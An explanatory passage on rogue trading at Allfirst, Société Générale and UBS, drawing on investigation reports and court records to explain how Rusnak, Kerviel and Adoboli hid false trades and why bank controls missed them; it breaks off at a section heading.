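Getting money was harder for Rusnak, as it had been for Leeson. In *Flimflams, Scams, and Ripoffs* (2017), an episode of Duke University's podcast Ways & Means, he recalled having to borrow from the bank's funding desk almost every day to hide his losses. In 2001, after auditors and finance staff asked questions, Ray told him to use less of the bank's money.

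He responded by selling real options that brought in large premiums immediately but were almost certain to cost Allfirst money a year later. The sales were effectively loans, and five of them raised about $300 million. He then made false entries to show that Allfirst had bought the options back, so his use of the bank's money appeared to fall while some $380 million of liabilities went unrecorded.

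This last solution was temporary. Citibank had paid $125 million for the first option, which ran until 20 February 2002. Allfirst would then have had to honour a trade that its books no longer showed. Rusnak could get around the control on his funding only by creating a debt to an outside bank, which kept its own records.

Rusnak was less clever than he can be made to sound. The bank never made some of the changes he supposedly defeated, and its staff kept telling him about their concerns. He attended the meeting about the prime brokerage accounts, and the analysts asked him for the suspect spreadsheet. Staff also tended to fix a weakness without checking how he had already used it.

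The two-week absence rule failed in a similar way. Rusnak took holidays, but Allfirst let him keep trading from his computer, so no colleague had to take over his positions. In 1996, the Federal Reserve had warned against this kind of remote access.

### Pressure on the people who checked

Rusnak could be charming with managers, but many in the back office found him arrogant and abusive. Some documents from the time describe him threatening to have staff fired. The head of the back office collected emails from his staff about this behaviour and took the matter to Cronin. Cronin called a meeting and asked everyone to treat each other with respect, but he seems to have done little else.

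Ray made the pressure worse. He had hired Rusnak, knew little about currency trading, and defended him whenever questions arose. He even tried to have the risk assessment staff send him their questions about Rusnak's trading instead of asking Rusnak. After managers accepted enough late or mismatched confirmations, some back-office staff apparently came to see the process as a pointless formality. One of their managers suggested telling the internal auditors about the trouble with confirmations, but nobody did.

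Rusnak has said much the same. He told Ways & Means that people rarely question a trader, and that they did what he told them when he spoke forcefully. He also blamed bonuses, which he said gave every layer of management an interest in a trader's profits. The evidence for this second point is weaker at Allfirst. Rusnak's bonus was 30 per cent of his net trading profits above five times his salary, but the bonuses of his superiors in the treasury depended on the whole bank's profits.

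Because of their deference, the staff also failed to use evidence from outside. In March 2000 Citibank asked AIB whether Allfirst could cover a settlement of more than $1 billion. AIB asked Allfirst's risk assessment staff to look into it discreetly, and they correctly explained that Citibank owed Allfirst a larger sum in return. Nobody asked why a trader with such small limits had positions of that size.

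In May 2001 a market source told AIB that Allfirst was trading currencies very heavily. AIB's chief executive phoned Cronin, who replied that nothing unusual had happened and that average daily turnover was $159 million. In the period after his reply, actual turnover was at least three or four times that. From June, Cronin received daily reports that sometimes showed nearly $4 billion of trades, but he did not move to close Rusnak's positions until January 2002.

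### How the back office found the false trades

In early December 2001 a back-office supervisor noticed two trade tickets without confirmations on the desk of the employee who confirmed currency options. The employee said the trades offset each other and were with Asian banks. The supervisor replied that all trades needed confirming, and that these two did not offset each other because they had different expiry dates. He says he told the employee to confirm them and all similar trades. The employee remembers only an instruction to look into it. Neither man followed it up, and the supervisor assumed the confirmations had arrived.

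Cronin had meanwhile become worried for a different reason. He had told Rusnak to cut his use of the bank's balance sheet to below $150 million by the end of the year. Rusnak did so, but in mid-January his use jumped to well over $200 million in a single day. Cronin also learned that currency turnover in December had been $25 billion. On 28 January he told a staff meeting that the bank was closing Rusnak's positions.

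After hearing this, the supervisor asked on 30 January whether Rusnak was still trading. The employee showed the supervisor two more tickets without confirmations and gave the same explanation as before. This time the supervisor had the employee go through the option tickets, and they found 12 unconfirmed trades. The employee called the Asian banks that night. Those he reached either had no record of the options or did not trade such options.

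The next morning, the head of the back office gave Rusnak another chance by telling him that staff were having trouble confirming the trades. By the following morning, Rusnak had left 12 written confirmations on the employee's desk. He had made them on his own computer, with counterfeit bank logos, and kept them in a file called "fake docs". The staff thought they looked false and insisted on confirming the trades by telephone. Rusnak lost his temper and threatened to resign. Ray agreed that the documents looked odd but warned that losing Rusnak's profits would force job cuts in the back office.

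On Sunday night three of them stayed at the office until one or two in the morning, trying to reach the Asian banks and Rusnak, who had promised them a broker's telephone number. He did not come to work on Monday 4 February, and the head of the back office and Ray finally told Cronin about the false trades.

Rusnak gave a different explanation in The Irish Times' *Clean living*, saying that the fraud came out during the checks that preceded the sale of Allfirst. A possible sale may well have worried him, but the investigators' day-by-day account does not mention a buyer. According to that account, Cronin's decision prompted the supervisor to look again, and the calls to Asia provided the proof.

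On the podcast Rusnak also argued that no protection scheme can work unless the auditors are smarter than the traders, which he thought they rarely were. The way he was caught is poor evidence for that, because it required only that the supervisor know the policy covered every trade and that the employee telephone a bank without going through Rusnak. AIB's advisers accordingly recommended confirming all trades immediately, even when no cash was due.

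## Société Générale: a trader who knew when each check would run

Jérôme Kerviel cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in January 2008. He had worked in the departments that check traders and knew roughly when each check took place, so he could enter a false trade, leave it in the system while it was useful, and cancel it before anybody asked the other party about it. Unlike Leeson, he did not run his own back office, and nobody had agreed to skip confirming his trades, as had happened at Allfirst.

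The fullest account is *Mission Green*, a report that Société Générale's inspection department finished in May 2008. Because of the criminal investigation, the inspectors could not question Kerviel's assistant about his role, and they never interviewed Kerviel's former manager, who had left. Their employer also had an interest in showing that it had been deceived. They still criticised its managers at length, and most of what follows relies on trading records and emails that are hard to dispute.

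### From the middle office to a €49 billion position

Kerviel joined the bank in 2000 and worked in its middle offices until he became a trader in 2005, according to Société Générale's *Explanatory note about the exceptional fraud* (2008). His desk sold turbo warrants, options that are cancelled early if a share or index reaches a set price. He was supposed to hedge these warrants and, from July 2007, to profit from mispriced warrants issued by competitors. The desk's eight traders shared a limit of €125 million on their net position at the end of the day.

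In July 2005 Kerviel's manager noticed that he had an unhedged position of about €10 million in shares of the insurer Allianz, and reprimanded him informally. The manager did not notice the false trades Kerviel was using to hide it, the earliest that the inspectors found. By August 2006 Kerviel's hidden positions had reached about €140 million.

The manager resigned in January 2007, and for two and a half months nobody directly supervised the desk. In March, Kerviel himself signed off the monthly profit of his main trading book. By the end of that month he had bet €5.5 billion on a fall in share indices, mostly the German DAX.

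That bet passed €30 billion in July. He closed it in August, built another of €30 billion by the end of October, and finished the year with a hidden profit of about €1.5 billion. Between 2 and 18 January 2008 he bet €49 billion on a rise, which was more than the bank's capital. The bank closed the position over three days in a falling market and lost €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after deducting the 2007 profit.

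Kerviel therefore spent the last weeks of 2007 hiding a profit of €1.5 billion, which would have been as hard to explain as a loss because nobody could have earned it within the desk's limit. He reported trading profits of €43 million for the year, including €25 million from trading on the bank's own account. The inspectors could trace only about €3 million of that €25 million to his assigned trading. They found no sign of embezzlement, though higher reported profits would have increased his bonus.

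### Entries that were gone before the check

Like the trader in the earlier example who entered a fake sale of 980 contracts, Kerviel used fictitious trades to make real positions look hedged. The inspectors found three kinds of false entry:

- 947 fictitious trades that offset his real positions and the unrealised gains or losses on them;
- 115 fictitious transactions in matching pairs, which created a false gain or loss without changing his net position;
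- at least nine false provisions, which are adjustments that staff normally use to correct small errors in the computer's valuation.

In one pair of the second kind, dated 1 March 2007, Kerviel recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 shares in the solar company SolarWorld at €63 and a sale of the same number at €53. The pair added nothing to the net position, which the limit check measured, but its false loss of €22.7 million hid a real gain.

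All of these entries would have failed a proper confirmation, so Kerviel relied on timing. Following ordinary market practice, the bank confirmed trades with a delayed start only a few days before that start. It reconciled trades with its own subsidiaries once a month and checked provisions only at the end of the month. Trades with a placeholder instead of a counterparty's name did not reach the back office until somebody questioned them. Kerviel cancelled each entry before or when its check was due and replaced it with a new one. Six of the nine provisions lasted no more than three days. The risk system always showed a hedge, though seldom the same one for long.

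The inspectors' tables also show that he rarely claimed to have traded with anyone outside the bank. Of the 1,062 transactions of the first two kinds, 779 had a placeholder instead of a named counterparty and 273 named a company in the Société Générale group. Only ten named an outside institution, and eight of those led to his discovery.

These counts are not exact. The inspectors compiled them mainly from trades Kerviel had cancelled, and a few of the 358 with a blank counterparty may have been typing errors. The bank also had to drop the claim in its January note that he had misused colleagues' access codes. A month later, Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008) reported that the seven suspected incidents were unproven, and the final report found no case in which he had used someone's login without their knowledge. He could enter provisions,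 normally a job for assistants, because the software did not stop traders from doing so.

This method took a lot of work, and Kerviel was reluctant to go on holiday. The head of the wider Delta One group, two levels above him, raised the matter four times but accepted his explanations, which repeatedly cited his father's death. The bank did not make him take leave, so his case does not show whether forced leave would have exposed him.

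### The checks that did not exist

The inspectors concluded that control staff had mostly done what their procedures required, and that the procedures had gaps. In early 2008 nobody in the operations division was reviewing:

- cancelled or modified trades;
- trades with a delayed start;
- trades with a placeholder instead of a counterparty;
- positions with a very large gross value;
- provisions and similar adjustments made during the month.

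The inspectors thought these reviews would probably have revealed the fraud. The case for reviewing cancellations is especially strong, because the inspectors later used his cancelled trades to find the false ones. A routine report would also have included many honest corrections by other traders, but few traders would have had hundreds of cancelled trades with no counterparty.

A gross limit would have counted about €60 billion when Kerviel had a real position of €30 billion and false hedges of about the same size. But a gross limit is harder to design, because the desk legitimately bought and sold large amounts of similar assets to earn small price differences, so large gross figures were normal there. The bank would have needed a limit that reflected how much hedging the desk really did.

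As at Barings, the real trades could also be traced through cash. Kerviel's futures required deposits, which the bank paid through Fimat, its brokerage subsidiary. From April 2007 his main book accounted for about a quarter of the deposits that the equity derivatives division owed Fimat's Frankfurt office, and for up to 60 per cent in early November. Fimat sent a daily statement with a breakdown by account, and one account belonged solely to Kerviel's book. The staff who received the statement were responsible for covering the total and did not know whose account it was.

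In the first 18 days of January 2008, the back office had to top up these deposits with more than €500 million in cash on five occasions. It had done so only once in all of 2007. No procedure required anyone to react to this. A monthly spreadsheet showed what the deposits cost each book, but its only recipient, a manager five levels above Kerviel, was too senior to study it in detail. The two managers who might have recognised the problem did not receive it.

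The daily margin payments were less revealing because the bank paid each clearing firm a single total for many traders. Even with hindsight, the inspectors could not see Kerviel's gains and losses in those totals before mid-January.

Kerviel's direct manager received a cash forecast for each book every morning. In June and July 2007, Kerviel's main book had an average cash shortfall of about €1 billion, compared with an average of €110 million over the year for a similar warrant book in Germany. On 31 July the division's treasurer told the head of Delta One about two loans of €500 million to Kerviel's book. The manager asked Kerviel whether he needed to renew them, and he replied that a client's repayment had made them unnecessary.

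### Seventy-four alerts

The inspectors found 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades between June 2006 and January 2008, counting as an alert any email exchange in which control staff discussed an anomaly. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, meaning that false trades were one of several causes. They could not link the other ten to the fraud.

| What staff were checking | Alerts | Directly linked to the fraud |
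|---|---|---|
| Market risk limits and stress tests | 25 | 2 |
| Front-office figures against the accounts | 13 | 12 |
| Front-office trades against the back office's records | 10 | 9 |
| Large changes in account balances | 7 | 0 |
| Details of newly entered trades | 6 | 3 |
| Accounts of different companies in the group | 5 | 5 |
| Other checks | 8 | 8 |

The three comparisons of records produced 28 alerts, 26 of them directly linked to the fraud. The risk checks produced almost as many alerts, but only two were directly linked to it, and the risk staff blamed most of these anomalies on recurring problems with the computer systems. The comparisons were therefore finding the false trades fairly often, and the larger problem was how staff responded.

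For example, the comparison between the bank and ClickOptions, a subsidiary that Kerviel often named as his counterparty, showed a €7 million difference in profit in January 2007. The difference was €242 million in May. There were two more in June, of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion, and another in July, of €0.8 billion. Each time, the accountants asked the operations staff, as the procedure required, and were told that somebody had entered the wrong counterparty. The accountants did not tell their managers, even about the largest differences.

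Other staff who found a discrepancy asked Kerviel himself. He would say that the trade was a mistake or a temporary entry, and cancel or change it. The discrepancy disappeared, and they closed the matter. In May 2007, for instance, staff noticed that one of his trades matured on a Saturday. The trade was fictitious, but they did not check his explanation.

PwC (2008), the accounting firm that reviewed the bank's findings, said this confused resolving discrepancies with checking the explanations for them. Resolving the discrepancy is usually enough when the cause is an honest mistake, because cancelling a wrong entry corrects the books. A fictitious trade also disappears when the trader cancels it, but the real position it was hiding remains. When staff checked only that the discrepancy was gone, Kerviel could end their investigation by cancelling the trade.

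When a verbal answer was not enough, he sometimes forwarded a forged email. The inspectors found seven, most of which supposedly came from outside banks or brokers, including Deutsche Bank and JPMorgan, according to the charges listed by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2012). Société Générale's email archive contained no incoming messages from the named senders on the relevant dates, so a search would have exposed each forgery.

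Kerviel also varied his false trades so that he would not keep dealing with the same control staff. Different teams handled different kinds of anomaly, and no one collected all the alerts about a single trader. Someone who saw all the ClickOptions differences and the trades with missing counterparties together would have had much more reason to doubt him than any one employee did.

Managers did hear about some anomalies. In April and May 2007 the middle office told the head of Delta One and his superior that Kerviel's explanations for certain accounting differences did not make sense, and neither reacted. That November the futures exchange Eurex sent two letters of inquiry. In one question it cited the purchase of 6,000 DAX contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion, in two hours. The compliance department obtained Kerviel's explanations and passed them to his direct manager to verify, but the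 manager did not pursue the matter.

Many accounts, including Société Générale's *10 points to better understand the Jérôme Kerviel affair* (2016), give the number of alerts as 75. The figure probably comes from the interim report of February 2008, whose table adds up to 75. The inspectors later revised the list to 74. Neither figure is a count of missed warnings. The 74 include the alert that finally exposed Kerviel, one that he started himself by asking why his brokerage fees were so high, and several that concern the same few trades.

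The total also makes the fraud look more obvious than it was at the time. The alerts were spread over 19 months in an understaffed middle office whose trading volumes had doubled in a year. After the discovery, the inspectors looked for similar warning signs elsewhere in the investment bank and examined 315 employees, none of whom had used Kerviel's methods. Such alerts evidently have many innocent causes, which helps explain why staff were so ready to believe him. Even so, they should not have accepted a billion-euro difference without checking with the counterparty.

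### Eight cancelled trades and an older copy of the data

At the end of 2007, Kerviel was hiding his €1.5 billion profit with eight fictitious forwards, which are private agreements to buy or sell at a later date. Their face value was about €40 billion. The supposed counterparty, ClickOptions, was part of the Société Générale group, and the bank's daily report on counterparty risk excluded trades within the group.

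On 2 January 2008 he arranged to change the counterparty to Baader, a small German broker. The monthly comparison with ClickOptions may have been the reason, though the inspectors don't say so. The change took effect the next day, but technical faults delayed the data that the risk department needed. On Monday 7 January the department's report showed an exposure to Baader so large that staff suspected an error.

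A support team asked Kerviel about the exposure on 8 January. The employee who received his answer later admitted she had not understood it. On the evening of 9 January, after two more requests from a colleague, he said he had cancelled the trades. The exposure disappeared from the next report, and the risk department closed the alert. To keep the profit hidden, Kerviel had his assistant enter a provision of about €1.5 billion.

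Most of the earlier alerts had ended this way. But at 11.47 on 8 January, about 32 hours before the cancellation, the back office had sent the finance department a copy of its data to calculate how much capital regulators would require the bank to hold against its year-end positions. Kerviel's cancellation removed the trades from the live system but not from the copy.

The calculation was ready on 15 January and showed that the eight trades added about €3 billion to the bank's risk-weighted assets, the total on which its capital requirement depended. Baader was small and had no agreement with the bank to exchange collateral. This had helped Kerviel, because the false trades led to no margin calls, but it also meant that the capital rules treated them as very risky.

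At first, the employee who had done the calculation heard that Kerviel had cancelled the trades. The risk department had accepted that explanation, but finance still needed to know what the trades had been to decide whether to include them in its year-end figures. Kerviel told her that they represented a payment he owed. She did not understand this and went to her manager.

On 16 January several departments passed the question between them, and they could easily have dropped it. Kerviel had falsely claimed that the accounting staff had approved his treatment of the trades. A middle-office team said it had received confirmations, but it was relying on a forged document. One accountant asked for further checks, though he thought he was probably being overzealous, and that evening he called an urgent meeting.

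At the meeting on 17 January, Kerviel learned that the missing collateral agreement was causing the problem. He said that the real counterparty was Deutsche Bank, a change that cut the figure from about €3 billion to €390 million. He had now changed the name on the same trades twice. Two finance staff phoned him afterwards and asked for a signed contract or a document that the legal department had approved.

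On Friday 18 January, finance staff contacted Kerviel's own division, where a colleague was surprised by the size of the trades and the choice of a small broker. He went to Kerviel's desk and pressed him for an explanation. At 12.59 Kerviel sent him a forged email from Deutsche Bank. That evening managers met, and one offered to call a man he knew at Deutsche Bank.

On Saturday, Deutsche Bank said it did not recognise the trades. Kerviel then admitted creating fictitious trades. By early Sunday afternoon, Société Générale had worked out the size of his real position, which he had built separately from the eight trades. It began selling the position on Monday.

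The copy kept the question open until a call to Baader settled it. Before that call, more than ten employees had spent four days discussing documents and explanations that came from Kerviel. The risk department had raised an alert about the same eight trades on 7 January, and calling Baader then would probably have given the same result while Kerviel was still building the €49 billion position.

Kerviel knew the timetable of the ordinary checks very well, but he apparently did not know, or forgot, that finance kept a copy of the trades from the day before he cancelled them. The people who made the copy were preparing a routine report for regulators, not trying to catch him.

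### The assistant who entered trades for him

Kerviel may also have had help. A middle-office assistant recorded his trades and did the first checks on them. On paper the assistant was independent of the traders, because he reported to the operations division. The inspectors found that the assistant had entered almost 15 per cent of the fictitious trades, as well as seven provisions of more than €50 million each, though ordinary provisions rarely exceeded €1 million.

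On 31 December 2007 he sent Kerviel an email with a valuation of €1,464,129,513 in the subject line. The inspectors put the hidden profit on that date at €1,487 million and argued that nobody could have come so close without knowing about the fictitious trades. In July 2007 he had also answered a middle-office question by repeating Kerviel's explanation word for word. Colleagues may have trusted the explanation more because it came from outside the front office.

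This is serious evidence, but the inspectors called it an indication and left the question to the courts. Their interim report in February had found no sign of collusion. An assistant's job includes entering what a trader asks for, and this one had not been able to give the inspectors his side. The courts held Kerviel alone criminally responsible. The judgment of the Cour d'appel de Paris lists him as the only defendant, and the assistant was never convicted of helping him.

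The bank had put a second person between Kerviel and the books, but that person worked for Kerviel's business every day and took many of the entries from him. This weakened dual control, whether or not the second person knew what he was doing.

### What his managers knew

According to the Mail & Guardian, Kerviel accused the bank in 2008 of negligence for failing to notice his false trades. He later argued that his superiors had known what he was doing and had encouraged him.

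The bank's own report gives this claim some support. Kerviel's first manager let him bet on the direction of the market during the day, which was not part of his job, and exchanged emails with him about it from November 2004. His later managers had access to the cash forecasts and saw his reported profits rise sixfold in a year. The bank also had a financial reason to deny that it knew. It was claiming damages from Kerviel and had deducted the loss from its taxes. In its *Kerviel case* (2016), the bank acknowledged that the deduction could have been called into question if senior executives had deliberately chosen not to have controls.

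The bank replies that Kerviel hid everything that mattered. According to its 2016 statement, he told investigators that "Societe Generale did not know about my positions" before he changed his defence. The bank also argues that no bank would knowingly risk more than its entire capital on one trader's bet.

Kerviel's managers most likely tolerated smaller breaches and ignored strong warnings, but did not know about positions of tens of billions of euros. The best support for this is the profit he hid. He negotiated his 2007 bonus on the basis of reported profits in the tens of millions, although he had made about €1.5 billion. If his managers had known and approved, he would have had every reason to mention the larger figure. His forged emails are weaker evidence than the bank suggests, because managers who secretly approved of the trades would also have needed him to deceive the control staff.

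The criminal courts accepted the bank's account of who was guilty. In October 2010 a Paris court convicted Kerviel of breach of trust, forgery, using forged documents and fraudulently entering data into a computer system. It sentenced him to five years in prison, two of them suspended, and ordered him to repay €4,915,610,154. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the conviction and the damages in 2012.

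The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for such cases, let the conviction stand in March 2014 but cancelled the damages because the appeal judges had ignored the bank's faults. Le Club des juristes (2016) explained that this was a large change in the law. Until then, French criminal courts could not reduce the compensation for a deliberate property crime, even if the victim's carelessness had contributed to the loss.

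In September 2016, a court in Versailles reconsidered the damages, found Kerviel only partly responsible for the loss and ordered him to pay €1 million, about 0.02 per cent of the original sum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2018). *La responsabilisation de la Société Générale* (Ouriemmi and Gérard, 2017) concludes that the bank became accountable in civil law, while Kerviel remained the only guilty party in criminal law.

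The main decision in favour of Kerviel's claim came from a Paris labour court in June 2016. According to the bank, the court awarded him about €450,000 and held that the bank had known about his misconduct before January 2008, because it had already seen him exceed trading limits. The bank appealed. Even if the court was right, its finding that the bank knew of some misconduct does not establish that the bank knew about the €30 billion or €49 billion positions.

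### What the bank changed

France's Banking Commission fined Société Générale for weaknesses in its controls. The bank began adding the missing checks within days of the discovery. It planned reviews of cancelled and modified trades, limits on gross positions, confirmation of trades within the group, and a procedure for passing alerts to more senior staff. Société Générale's *Report of the Board of Directors to the General Shareholders Meeting* (2008) put the cost of the whole programme at more than €100 million over two years.

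PwC examined the first ten measures at the end of April 2008 and found the work uneven. Technical problems still prevented the bank from monitoring deposits and margin payments for each trading book. Some new reports listed so many routine trades that they burdened the staff who had to read them. PwC also pointed out that the bank's inspectors had identified some of the weaknesses Kerviel used before he was caught, and that the bank had been slow to correct them.

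Other banks could now read in detail how Kerviel had escaped detection. UBS reviewed its controls in response, about three years before it discovered its London trader's losses.

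## UBS: losses after a review of rogue trading

In July 2008, six months after Société Générale caught Kerviel, UBS examined how much it could lose to a trader like him. Operational Risk Control, a team in the bank's second line of defence, carried out the review. It took account of advice the FSA had published in March after speaking to some 50 of the largest trading banks in London.

The team accepted that UBS could not prevent all unauthorised trading, but it found no weakness that a trader could systematically exploit for long. According to the FSA, it did criticise reports on cancelled and amended trades for not identifying abnormal patterns, the lack of useful information for supervisors about their desks, and control staff for not challenging traders enough. It also suggested a separate review of the controls on exchange-traded funds (ETFs), because that business was more complex.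 ETFs are investment funds whose shares trade on a stock exchange, and most track an index.

UBS gave these findings to the FSA, which was satisfied with the bank's plans to fix the problems. By December 2008 Kweku Adoboli, a trader on the London ETF desk, was hiding unauthorised trades. He continued until September 2011, and the bank's $2.3 billion loss came from his trading in the final three months.

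Most of the detail comes from an independent investigation that the British and Swiss regulators told UBS to commission. The FSA's notice summarises it, and UBS settled early instead of contesting the findings.

### Why UBS dropped the ETF review

Operational Risk Control returned to the subject in December 2010 and concluded that UBS had dealt with all four points.

| Concern in July 2008 | Conclusion in December 2010 | Situation in summer 2011 |
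|---|---|---|
| Reports on cancelled and amended trades missed abnormal patterns | A new computer system was sending alerts to supervisors | The desk's new supervisor did not receive these reports |
| Supervisors lacked useful information | The new system had improved supervision | Managers heard of four limit breaches in about three weeks and disciplined nobody |
| Control staff did not challenge traders enough | Communication and training had solved the problem | Staff cleared breaks on the trader's word |
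| The ETF business might need its own review | A recent internal audit had covered the desk | Adoboli had been hiding trades there since December 2008 |

The audit may not have been an adequate substitute for the ETF review, although avoiding two examinations of the same desk within months sounds sensible. An audit can cover a desk without testing how a trader there might hide a loss, and the FSA does not say what this one tested.

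The FSA does describe an internal audit of June 2010, which may or may not be the same one. It found, among other things, that desk supervisors did not always receive the reports they needed. The auditors rated this a medium risk, so it did not go to the board's committees. The rules let them close a medium-risk problem on documentary evidence, without testing whether the fix worked. They were satisfied with the fix, but by the following summer the ETF desk had the same problem.

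In October 2011 UBS (2011) told the American securities regulator that two sets of controls had not been effective on 31 December 2010. One set covered confirming trades in its equities business that settled more than 15 days after the trade date, and monitoring changes to those trades. The other covered reconciling trades between its own desks. The follow-up review had reported improvements in December 2010.

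A separate ETF review might not have caught Adoboli. In the summer of 2008 there was probably nothing to find, though the reviewers could have tightened the checks before he started hiding trades. By December 2010 he had been doing so for two years, but on a much smaller scale than in 2011. Reviewers who confirmed a sample of the desk's trades would have had some chance of finding a false one, depending on how many were on the books that day. They would also have had a good chance of discovering that nobody was confirming the later-settling trades.

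### What Adoboli learned in the back office

Adoboli worked in UBS's back office from September 2003 to December 2005, then became a trader, and joined the ETF desk in September 2006, according to LCCSA's *UBS 'rogue trader' sobs* (2012), a report from his trial. The BBC's *Kweku Adoboli jailed for fraud over £1.4bn UBS loss* dates his start as a trader to 2006. Some early press coverage left out the back-office years, but Adoboli told the court about his experience in "settlement and trade support".

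Prosecutors said this experience had made him "intimately aware" of the bank's controls and able to get round them. He replied that every trader and settlement clerk has a duty to understand the systems, and that his knowledge had simply helped him do his job.

He had a point, although the jury convicted him of fraud. The weaknesses that mattered most in 2011 did not exist when he left the back office, because UBS introduced the new alert system years later. His time there probably taught him how staff handle a break and what kind of explanation they accept. He would have had to learn the rest as a trader, from what people did and did not ask him.

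### False hedges and a hidden reserve

Adoboli used futures to bet on American, German and other European share indices, and made the bets look hedged. The FSA describes three kinds of misleading entry:

- internal futures trades with no desk on the other side, which the traders' risk system accepted under the general label "internal";
- real futures trades that he entered late in the risk system, although the settlement system already held them;
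- false ETF trades, some with a settlement date well in the future.

Staff could find the first two by reconciling UBS's own systems. A false ETF trade that was not due to settle for weeks was harder to find this way. Confirming the trade was the surest test, but UBS was not confirming trades that settled later. Kerviel had also relied on trades with a delayed start, but UBS at least had the right check on paper.

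At one stage the bank risked losing $11.8 billion, according to the trial judge's *Sentencing remarks of Mr. Justice Keith* (2012).

Adoboli also kept a reserve of undeclared profit, which he called the "Umbrella". He could hold back profit on good days and release it on bad ones, so the desk's reported results were smoother than its real ones. John Hughes, the most senior of the desk's four traders, usually reported the desk's profit and loss at the end of the day. He learned of the reserve in a chat message on 20 January 2011, according to a 2014 notice from the Financial Conduct Authority, the FSA's successor.

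Hughes said he felt "a bit sick" at first. Within three weeks he supported the idea, and in April he asked Adoboli for some of the money to cover a loss of his own. He admitted that he had been "lying every day" to managers. The authority banned him from the industry and held that his silence had kept UBS from identifying the unauthorised trading, although it did not accuse him of knowing about the false hedges. A colleague at the next desk can see things that reports leave out, but Hughes benefited from the reserve and would have lost his job for exposing it.

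### Alerts for a supervisor who had moved on

In April 2011 UBS moved the ETF desk into another division. The desk's previous supervisor had sat close to the traders in London, but the new one worked in New York. FINMA's *UBS trading losses in London* (2012), a statement from the Swiss regulator, says that UBS made no specific arrangements for handing over the monitoring.

The new alert system, the Supervisory Control Portal, drew on the bank's trading and risk systems to produce reports of cancelled, amended and late trades for a supervisor to approve. The report on ETF trades kept going to the previous supervisor in London. The report on futures did not work until 26 August 2011, and for the 19 days from then until Adoboli confessed, it went only to the traders on the desk, whose own trades it listed.

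According to FINMA, the former supervisor received and acknowledged warnings though he was no longer responsible for the desk. This may have been worse than no reply, because the senders could assume that somebody was dealing with them. Operations staff could also mark items in the portal for a supervisor's attention, but they appear never to have done so. FINMA found that the bank had failed to produce one important control report for several months without anyone noticing. Staff can easily mistake a missing report for a quiet period. UBS could have guarded against this by having each supervisor sign for a report every day, even an empty one.

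The Local, a news site, reported from the trial that Adoboli still asked his former supervisor, a Mr Greenidge, for advice and told him in late April about an exposure of $200 million. Greenidge replied, "you do know you are properly mad?" But he told the court that he did not know the desk's limits.

Those limits were $50 million overnight and $100 million during the day. The desk broke them four times between 23 June and 15 July. Once, Adoboli told his New York manager that he had made $6 million on a position of more than $200 million, and the manager congratulated him. FINMA says the manager only later reminded Adoboli to ask permission, and the FSA adds that the manager also informed his own supervisor. UBS had meanwhile given Adoboli pay rises and accepted him onto a junior management programme, despite repeated breaches of compliance rules.

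The desk's revenue should have prompted questions too. It was $9 million in all of 2010, $21 million in the first quarter of 2011 and $52 million in the second. Managers expected some increase because the desk had moved and had higher limits, but revenue grew several times faster than the limits did. Product control could not have explained the rise from the desk's end-of-day positions, yet it did not ask for a detailed explanation.

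### A desk that staff expected to make mistakes

UBS found many of the contradictions in Adoboli's records. In an October 2011 memo quoted in Computer Weekly's *UBS systems detected $2bn rogue trader fraud, admits CEO Sergio Ermotti*, the interim chief executive wrote that the bank's systems had detected unauthorised or unexplained activity but staff had not investigated it sufficiently. His account is true of the breaks, but it leaves out the confirmations that UBS was not making.

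The operations division was responsible for confirmations and reconciliations, but the FSA found that its staff saw their main job as supporting the traders. They helped clear breaks using the traders' own explanations and seldom asked whether those explanations were true. Some middle-office staff hoped to become traders, which the FSA thought might have made them less willing to challenge the front office. The investigators did not check this for individual employees, so it is only a plausible guess.

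According to FINMA, everybody in the London trading room knew that the ETF desk caused many reconciliation errors, often by entering trades late or wrongly. Junior operations staff expected breaks from the desk, so they did not investigate them or report them to managers. This makes some sense if the errors are honest, because a busy desk with poor paperwork will produce a lot of them. But it meant that a break that would have looked alarming on a tidy desk looked normal on Adoboli's, even when the unexplained amounts began to exceed $1 billion in the summer of 2011.

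The operations division's reports to managers also measured the wrong thing. They tracked how efficiently staff were clearing breaks, but a count of breaks by trader might have revealed a pattern. A trader who clears his breaks quickly improves the efficiency figure, whatever caused them.

Two reconciliations found that one of Adoboli's internal futures trades had no other side. This break stayed on the daily list of exceptions from mid-July until August, when Adoboli reversed the trade. A junior employee accepted his explanation and cleared the break, so product control never heard about it.

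His managers did hear about other breaks. On 8 August they learned that he had entered real futures trades late. The supervisor spoke to him and told operations that he would correct the positions that day. On 19 August they learned of more internal trades with no other side. Adoboli said he was building a position for an ETF provider, had been too busy to enter the ETFs, and had used internal futures as a stand-in. The managers told him in writing that this was unacceptable but did not properly investigate whether his explanation was true. By admitting to bad paperwork, he gave them a reason to reprimand him, and the reprimand seemed to settle the matter.

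The July month-end check of the bank's balance sheet found a larger break, a difference of CHF 209 million on the ETF desk. Staff missed the 11 August deadline for clearing it. They took it to senior people in the division on 19 August and formally asked Adoboli for an explanation on 24 August. A finance committee in London discussed the break and decided that no money was at risk. Adoboli cleared it on 31 August, and operations confirmed the next day that the positions were flat. Two weeks later, he confessed to losses of about $2 billion.

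### Losses that product control agreed to leave out

Adoboli also asked product control to leave losses out of the desk's results. Product control could suspend part of a day's profit or loss if a trader had made an entry error or a price had arrived late. In August 2011 he requested suspensions worth $1.6 billion, about 22 times the desk's revenue for the first half of the year. A junior controller did not adequately challenge the requests or escalate them, and the daily profit report did not list suspensions separately until 18 August.

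According to FINMA, he persuaded product control that $1 billion of losses in the trading systems were mistakes he would soon correct. In fact, the losses were real and the system had calculated them correctly. The bank had designed suspensions for honest errors, so the controller needed to find out whether these were errors.

William Steward, an accountant in product control, began asking about the desk in August after receiving a report of a $3.57 billion discrepancy. He testified that such a large unmatched amount was "unusual, but not unknown", Bloomberg reported. Adoboli told him he had taken a shortcut because he was short of time. In a recorded call on 24 August, Adoboli complained about a demanding client, wild markets and missing colleagues. "It wasn't very impressive, but it made sense," Steward said. The explanation may have seemed more plausible because so many people already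 thought the desk was overworked and careless.

### How the loss came to light

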